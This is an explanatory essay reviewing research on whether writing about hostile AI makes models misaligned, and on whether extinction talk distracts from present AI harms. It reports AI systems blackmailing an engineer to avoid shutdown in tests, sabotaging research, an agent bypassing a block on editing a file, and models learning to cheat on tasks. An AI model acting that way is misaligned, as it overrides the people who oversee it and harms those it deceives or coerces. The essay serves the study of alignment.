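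The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed almost everything about AI and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. The third and fourth trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic documents showed AI systems facing a dilemma and behaving badly in the third model's case, and behaving well in the fourth's. They included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

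Tice and colleagues tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current AI's goals. Claude wrote the questions from existing work on AI safety. It based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts, including *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. The synthetic documents dealt with situations similar to those in these questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them, so these questions test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

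The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The last row is for another model, which saw documents about bad behaviour only during midtraining.

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
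| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |

The full title of the paper claims that AI discourse "causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". The evidence is stronger for alignment than for misalignment. Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices to a fifth of the ordinary rate or less. The effect carried over to the textbook questions, and most of it remained after post-training.

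Many of these documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and then decides against it, so they describe the danger as plainly as a warning would. They resemble news stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis, which seem to protect readers even though they mention suicide.

The evidence that hostile text does harm is more mixed. Including documents about bad behaviour throughout training raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model that had seen these documents made misaligned choices 27% of the time, against 35% for the ordinary model. It also did better than the ordinary model when the prompt told both to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it.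 If so, including text about hostile AI in training could make post-training more effective.

The same kind of text does much more harm late in training than early. The model in the last row saw only about a tenth as much text about bad behaviour, all of it late in training, yet its rate of misaligned choices rose to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. It was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. In another version, the researchers trained the model after midtraining on a final billion tokens, half of them about badly behaved AI. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned option more than 73% of the time on the article questions. These results support the hypothesis well, but nobody has a good explanation for why timing matters so much.

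Public warnings are scattered through the web, so their effect probably resembles that of documents spread throughout training more than that of documents concentrated at the end. If so, the experiment gives little reason to think that one more batch of warnings would make models worse. But the ordinary text already contained plenty of writing about AI, so only the filtered model provides evidence about the effect of that existing writing.

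### What the filter removed

Filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook ones. This is less direct evidence that existing writing about AI does harm than it first appears, because the filter removed much more than warnings and stories about killer robots. It rejected any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or a long list of other technical terms, as well as documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous".

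In all, it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. One of the rejected documents reported on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethics of military AI. Another was mostly a podcaster's advertisement for a free course on networking, followed by a guest's remark that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species.

The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of nearly all writing about AI and can't separate the effects of novels, news reports, research papers and warnings. The synthetic documents can't separate them either, because each set mixed several forms of writing. Nobody has yet tested whether researchers' warnings affect models more or less than fiction such as *The Terminator* does.

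Tice and colleagues also gave the base models a questionnaire on the "dark triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The filtered model again did worse than the ordinary one, scoring higher on these traits. The researchers think it had learned so little about how an AI system should behave that its answers were closer to guesses.

### What two-option questions can show

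Guessing also matters in the main test. A model that chose at random would be "misaligned" 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model's 45% is close to no preference. The 51% for the model with bad behaviour added throughout is also close to no preference, and doesn't show a strong tendency to betray its makers. The scores of 9% and 73% are much too far from 50% to be the result of guessing.

Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that answers by position will choose the misaligned option half the time. Suppose a model would choose the misaligned option 30% of the time based on content, but answers one question in five by position. Its score would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%, or 34%. This bias was strongest in the ordinary model, so it may account for some of the gap between it and the filtered model,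 though probably not most of it.

The questions measure something real. Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. They also trained their own models further on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which other researchers had found to cause many kinds of bad behaviour. The models then gave many more misaligned answers.

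But the result for GPT-5.2 also shows how much the answers depend on the role a model is playing. A base model's answer is a prediction of what "an AI" would do in a short written scenario. It doesn't show that the model would or could carry out a plan over several days. The researchers likewise describe their results as tests of propensity, not execution.

Training each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers could not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. The published margins of error cover differences in question wording, but not differences between training runs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same synthetic documents with larger models and found the expected effects on these questions, but no consistent effect in realistic conversations or tasks.

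AI systems could also become hostile for reasons that don't depend on what they have read. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't pursue the goal while it is off. A sufficiently capable system could work this out without reading any stories about rebellious machines. The filtered model still chose the misaligned option in 22% to 31% of cases before post-training, but it was too weak for anyone to tell whether those choices were strategic or confused.

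### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to a much more capable system. In 2025 it published tests in which an AI system handled a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that the company was about to shut the system down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

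The company's researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour when training Claude to be helpful and harmless. Claude might have picked it up from other training, such as training for capabilities. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer, technical version of the post, that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test Claude was acting on its own and using software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it.

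In one test, Claude had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved fairly often when the scenario called the AI "Claude", and much more often when the scenario gave it another, randomly chosen name. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, leaving older expectations about AI in place for AIs with other names.

The researchers then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They also trained it on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

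To see whether the benefit would last, the researchers used reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model to make them more harmless. The versions that had first trained on documents about the constitution behaved better than the others at the start and continued to do so throughout the training.

Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal artificial companion, worked far worse than documents close to the test questions. The models may have been too small to apply the novels' lesson to other situations, or the plots may have left too little room for it. Anthropic's stories focused on the AI character's reasons and state of mind, which might explain the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes such stories work.

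### Is science fiction to blame?

Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. This part of their account has the least support, because they did not compare a model trained with science fiction to one trained without it. They added good examples and saw better behaviour, but we would expect that whatever had caused the bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that science fiction was the cause.

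The experiment with names doesn't settle the question either. It suggests that Claude expected worse of other AIs than of itself, but doesn't show where those expectations came from. They could have come from research papers on AI safety, or even from fiction about people, since human characters in thrillers who discover an affair sometimes resort to blackmail.

Another of the company's results counts against putting too much weight on stories about AI. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice about an ethical dilemma where the user, rather than Claude, has a chance to break the rules. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples that closely resembled the tests took 85 million tokens to do as well. A model's behaviour can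 therefore improve a great deal without new stories about well-behaved AI.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because the company had trained it on situations similar to the test. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are stronger evidence, though a score of zero on a few scenarios can't rule out bad behaviour in others.

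Critics thought the explanation sounded like an excuse. The Next Web (2026) commented that an AI only playing the part of an evil AI is not very far from being one. That is a fair point about the harm, since it doesn't help a blackmail victim to learn that the blackmailer was imitating a character. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a different worry about blame. In a 2025 comment on Turner's post, he said he expected people to use the hypothesis as an easy way to mock those who warn about AI, as if their speculation were the real problem.

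Anthropic's own account gives little support to such mockery. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the company's safety training as well as the text Claude learned from, and Anthropic was responsible for the training and for choosing the text. Novelists had been writing about treacherous computers for decades before the company existed, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by their influence.

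## Whether later training removes what models learned from such writing

Companies train models further after pretraining and before release, so hostile text can do harm only if its influence survives that training. The AI Futures Project relied on this point when critics told it that publishing its scenario, *AI 2027*, might help to bring it about. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group's reply, argues that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does. It also argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, that developers could filter such stories out if they proved harmful, and that if bad stories make models worse, good stories should make them better.

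The claims about post-training and good stories are hard to reconcile, because if later training removes most of what a model learned from reading about AI, it should also remove what the model learned from good stories. Researchers have since tested both claims, mostly by training models on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and checking what remained after further training.

### What post-training misses

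AI Futures Project took its main evidence from ordinary chatbots. Claude's training text included many stories about sinister robots, but it mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be. It even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which internet writers and fictional robots don't typically share.

The group expected post-training to matter more over time, as companies spent a growing share of their computing power on training models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. It didn't find this reassuring, and described an incident in which people at Replit, a software company, told an AI agent not to edit an important file. The agent edited it anyway, apparently because that was the easiest way to finish its task. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the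 change. If training for success teaches models to treat rules as obstacles, AI could become dangerous even if models never learned from stories about dangerous AI.

A reader objected in the comments that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text in situations unlike any in its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about Claude's blackmail.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of tempting situations after pretraining on today's web, and in 10% if nobody had written about hostile AI. Post-training covers 98% of these situations and cuts the rate there to 0.1% in either case, but changes nothing in the other 2%. The overall rate is then about 0.5% with the writing about hostile AI and 0.3% without it. Post-training has removed nearly all the misbehaviour, but when the web includes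 that writing, about four-fifths of what remains occurs in the situations post-training missed, which may well be the rare, high-stakes ones that the warnings are about.

### Training on something else

OpenAI researchers led by Tomek Korbak tested what a model about the size of the company's o4-mini retains after later training. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on none. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training.

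On the two-option questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The researchers also ran seven tests based on more varied prompts. The model trained on good examples was less inclined to blackmail than the one trained on bad examples, but it did worse on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. The two did not differ clearly on the other five tests, and both did at least as well as the third model on all seven. When the models had to carry out tasks, all three had about the same average score.

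Documents about lying, power-seeking AI did not make this model behave worse in realistic tests. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the difference between good and bad behaviour more noticeable to the model, so it learned good behaviour more easily. The models may also have become better at noticing that they were in a test. The 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few to have a lasting effect.

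Later training on unrelated material can weaken an idea that a model has learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals.

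### A charter against a profit motive

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ignores price and favours the qualified crew that has had the least work that year. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.

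The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In all 8,192 examples, choosing by the charter and choosing by the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those 164 examples came to less than 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the documents whose effect they overrode. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change.

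The documents also helped models follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed, but the gain varied with the model and with what the documents contained. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. A model without the charter documents followed the other two clauses 19% of the time, compared with 53% for a model with them. In a smaller model, the documents raised the figure only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions.

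The effect was also small under reinforcement learning. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Most of these results come from one simple game, and the researchers usually ran each version only once. They did find similar weaknesses with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. They expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones.

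### From good motives to bad ones

Researchers implanted the charter on purpose as a good motive, whereas the worry about warnings is that models absorb bad motives from the web. The hopeful inference is that if 164 examples can override 190 million tokens of documents, a modest number of good examples should override a bad motive. One part of the experiment supports this. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

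But the profit motive was clearly harder to remove than the charter. That may be because the model had already learned from ordinary web text that businesses look for the lowest price, whereas nobody had written about the charter. A motive learned from millions of web pages over the whole of pretraining could be harder to remove than either, but this experiment can't show how much harder.

The 164 examples also worked because they showed the model what to do when the two motives conflicted. Much safety training is more like the ambiguous examples. A model that aims to be helpful and one that aims only to look helpful will give the same answers to most questions, so rewarding those answers doesn't favour either motive. When the examples in the experiment were ambiguous in this way, the documents determined which motive the model learned. Hostile text could have the same effect, especially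 for situations that developers can't easily stage, such as a real opportunity to take control of a company's computers.

On the other hand, if good motives are this fragile, a developer's own mistakes look more dangerous than essays about AI. A company that accidentally rewards cheating in one task out of fifty might undo much of its careful training, whatever the model had read.

### Beliefs that don't go deep

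*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies a case in which pretraining probably left a harmful association. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks often start to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users. A likely explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up other bad traits. In this case, later training seems to bring out what the model learned from the web instead of removing it.

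Other researchers had found that if the prompt during training says cheating is acceptable, the model learns to cheat but doesn't become worse in general. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result with documents. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents arguing that cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests, then rewarded it for cheating on programming problems.

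The documents had worked by every measure of what the model said. It described cheating favourably and held to that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Over several training runs, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, while the other models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The prompt still prevented the misalignment.

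When Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to associate cheating with judging actions by their consequences, the model that learned to cheat also began to reason about ethics that way. They conclude that documents at this scale can add a new association but can't reliably override an old one. A larger or better set of documents might override one, since they tested only one model and 200 million tokens is very little compared with pretraining.

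This weakens the case that a batch of good stories will cancel out the bad ones. It also makes Claude's pleasant conversation weaker evidence that post-training has dealt with the problem, because a model's stated views can change while its deeper associations stay the same.

### Why Anthropic's documents lasted

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories persisted through reinforcement learning. Their result probably differs from the others mainly because of what the later training rewarded. Anthropic followed its documents with harmlessness training, which pushed the model in the same direction. OpenAI followed its documents with training in mathematics and coding, Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted their documents, and Jose and Stastny rewarded the model for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would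 stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

Another result from Anthropic fits this explanation. Its researchers trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining a specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behaviour. For every number of examples tested, these models misbehaved less than models trained on the examples alone. A study by Desiree Cho and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about a constitution, also fits. According to Baines and colleagues, the documents helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure or when fine-tuning conflicted with them.

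The two companies also used different documents. OpenAI borrowed scenarios in which various fictional AI systems pick the right or wrong option, while Anthropic wrote at length about Claude's character and an AI's reasons for acting well. Anthropic's researchers separately found that examples with good reasoning worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated its experiments using the company's documents and training methods, so it is hard to tell how much of its success depends on the writing.

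### Whether "AI must not" can teach "AI does"

Many warnings and rules mention a bad act in order to forbid it, and a model might learn the act but miss the "not". *Negation Neglect* (2026), by Harry Mayne and colleagues, concerns models that fail to learn negations in training. Baines and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. This is plausible because models learn by predicting words, and "the system copied itself" and "the system never copied itself" differ by only one word.

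Still, models often learn from denials. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents saying that Claude never cheats made most of the models cheat slightly less. The good documents used by Tice and colleagues worked well even though many describe an AI considering a harmful act before rejecting it. A full account of why the AI refused gives the model much more to learn from than the word "not" alone.

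The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* come closer to backfiring. One opens with a real experiment from 2016, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It then describes how people took this as a warning and explains why they needn't have worried. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents like this strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment, even though the documents argued against it, but didn't test this directly.

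Negation is a bigger problem for reassurances and codes of conduct than for most warnings, because most warnings predict bad behaviour rather than deny or forbid it. For example, a writer might say that a future AI will probably deceive its makers, and that governments should therefore stop companies from building it. A model that understands this passage perfectly will still learn that people expect AI to deceive them.

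### What each remedy costs

Tice and colleagues provide the best comparison of filtering with adding good documents. The figures below are for their post-trained models when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last column is the average score on seven tests of knowledge and ability.

| Training text | Misaligned choices | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 49% |
| AI text filtered out | 28% | 48% |
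| Good documents added throughout | 9% | 45% |
| Good documents added only at the end | 9% | 47% |

Adding good documents had a far larger effect than filtering, but it lowered ability scores by two to four points, though some of that drop may be chance because each model was trained only once. A developer can also train an existing model on good documents, whereas filtering requires repeating pretraining from the start. But OpenAI's experiment gives reason to doubt that the benefit extends to realistic tasks unless later training supports it.

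Filtering on this scale also removes a lot of harmless text and leaves a model ignorant of subjects that AI safety researchers may want its help with. A narrower filter makes more sense. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model work out when people are watching it.

Writers can make narrow filtering easier by marking their texts. People who write tests for AI systems often include a unique string of characters so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. Someone publishing a frightening scenario could do the same in a minute. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't cover reviews, summaries or copies that omit it. At best it keeps one text out of training, and filtering out nearly all text about AI lowered misaligned choices by only six points in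 the table.

Withholding a warning forgoes whatever good it would have done, and probably improves AI systems very little. Suppose a training set of ten trillion tokens includes 1,000 web copies of a 20,000-token scenario. Those copies make up 0.0002% of the text. In the study by Tice and colleagues, misaligned choices, measured before post-training, rose by six points when documents about bad behaviour made up about 1% of the text. If the effect were proportional, this scenario would add about a thousandth of a point.

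The influence of such writing might not be proportional to its share of the training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs to corrupt a model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. However, such attacks typically teach the model to react to a rare phrase that appears nowhere else in the training set, whereas a story about hostile AI competes with a huge amount of other writing about AI. The argument that such writing is too small a share of the data to matter is weaker for texts about one named system. AI Futures Project reports an expert's concern that a later model might identify with such a system, and admits that an AI might recognise itself in *AI 2027* if the scenario proved accurate enough.

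### What a writer should do

Someone with a serious warning about AI has little reason to withhold it for fear of what models will learn. The experiments that found large effects used more documents than any author could write, usually added them late in training, and often found that further training removed the effects. Developers choose what text to train on, when to use it and what behaviour to reward afterwards, so they can do far more about the problem than authors can.

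A few precautions take little effort. An author can mark the text, leave out instructions for evading particular safety measures, and avoid casting a real, named model as the villain unless the evidence is about that model. A scenario can also include an AI that has the chance to do harm and explains why it won't. But authors shouldn't add a happy ending they don't believe in, because it would mislead human readers for the sake of a tiny effect on AI models.

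This advice would need revising if a company trained two large models, leaving the public warnings out of one model's training data, and found that the models still behaved differently after full post-training.

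## The case that talk of extinction diverts attention from other harms

A warning can do harm without making extinction any more likely. Some critics of the AI industry say that talk of human extinction distracts from the damage AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and weapons. They also doubt that such talk does much to prevent extinction. According to CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

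In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a more effective tactic in pointing to a future catastrophe. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it.

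In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In an article for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She doesn't think it matters whether the executives believe their warnings, because the warnings are convenient for them either way.

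The science writer Philip Ball focuses more on who counts as an expert. That month a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball complains in Prospect that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. He also argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers both proclaim how powerful AI is, which may appeal to investors.

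Other critics add that repeated alarms tire the public. These claims about attention, regulation and fatigue each need their own evidence. For example, extinction headlines might leave readers just as worried about bias as before, while lobbyists use the same headlines to weaken a law against it.

### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice.

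One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They mainly rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

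The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The rise in the third was smaller and could easily be due to chance, after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

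The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this means human extinction would matter about as much as biased software, so many participants may have reached the top of the scale or not really pictured extinction.

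The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the study shows that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about present harms. That goes too far, since only the first experiment found a clear increase. A commenter on the post pointed out that the study also doesn't test whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction.

The study is strong evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. But the researchers measured the effect of one brief exposure, and years of coverage might do more. Participants can also rate every danger ten out of ten, while a newspaper has to choose which dangers to put on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

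### Newsrooms, legislatures and grants

Blake Richards and three co-authors described in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 how talk of extinction might divert attention from other harms. Attention is limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so it tends to concentrate on one subject. This is plausible, but talk of extinction could have drawn attention from subjects unrelated to AI. It could also have drawn people to AI who then noticed its other harms.

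Extinction has not dominated the news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to classify the harms in the 16,312 articles that reported any. Half of these mentioned societal harms, mainly economic damage and deception, and 13% mentioned discrimination. Only 7% mentioned existential risks. The model often disagreed with human coders, so these figures are rough, but that disagreement can't explain so large a gap. Under 2% mentioned environmental harms, which gives some support to Lennard's complaint about data centres.

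State legislators have paid extinction even less attention. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 American state committees on AI. They found that 61% of the committees raised discrimination, but none raised the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. Of the research papers they used for comparison, 48% discussed that risk. At most 16% of the committees mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

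The committees discussed the benefits of AI in much more depth than any of its risks. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, and senators largely accepted the industry's promises about medicine and climate change. If anything drew attention away from present harms in the committees and hearings, it was more likely the promised benefits than the fear of extinction.

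The critics have a better case with the AI summit that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

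President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that month that hypothetical dangers divert money and legislators' attention. She nevertheless called the order "quite comprehensive". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, has since said that he was wrong. He cites the order as an early example of the two camps helping each other without meaning to. (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

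Funders also kept giving grants for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings made front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

Much more money has gone to a single organisation concerned with extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin made the gift in 2021, although the press reported it in 2024. There is no sign that he would otherwise have spent the money on fighting biased software.

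None of this rules out that talk of extinction has diverted some attention from present harms. Media coverage, laws and grants concerned with those harms might have grown faster without it, but no study has measured this.

### Which companies backed which rules

The claim about regulation describes a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry dominates the officials who oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. When Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, 15 named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence. The interviews show what these experts worry about, but not how often agenda-setting succeeds.

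Extinction warnings could help a large company delay rules on present harms and obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave critics an example of the second in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models.

OpenAI had taken a different line in Europe, where it lobbied for lighter rules by playing down the danger. According to documents obtained by *Time* magazine, it told officials in 2022 that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not in itself a high-risk system. It wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the European Union's AI Act. This approach is closer to the tobacco strategy than to the new one Kayser-Bril describes.

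A direct test came in August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes caused by AI. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered most small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

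Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. That month he also signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several against deepfakes, so in this case rules on present harms did better than rules on catastrophe.

The opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that the largest companies wanted rules about catastrophic risks to keep out competitors. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument, because a company that talked about extinction only to avoid regulation would presumably oppose a law about extinction too.

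Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 has other problems. He treats the March call for a pause in AI development as a possible industry manoeuvre, but the Future of Life Institute organised it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. He also says that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September and pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. But the version that negotiators agreed in December kept rules on uses such as hiring and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the original proposal.

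In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI, which would be a loss for people whom biased software might harm. But the reasons it gave were the burden on business and the late arrival of technical standards, not the need to concentrate on extinction.

The distraction argument can also suit a large company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was giving away its models at the time, and rules meant to prevent catastrophe might have stopped it from doing so.

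### Alarms that come to nothing

Meteorologists have the best data on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the difference between an average area and one with a higher share than five-sixths of areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

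False alarms don't always make people much less likely to heed later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on who left the second time. In a laboratory game about salting icy roads, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) found that fewer false alarms made participants only slightly more likely to follow advice. Telling participants the probability of freezing also helped.

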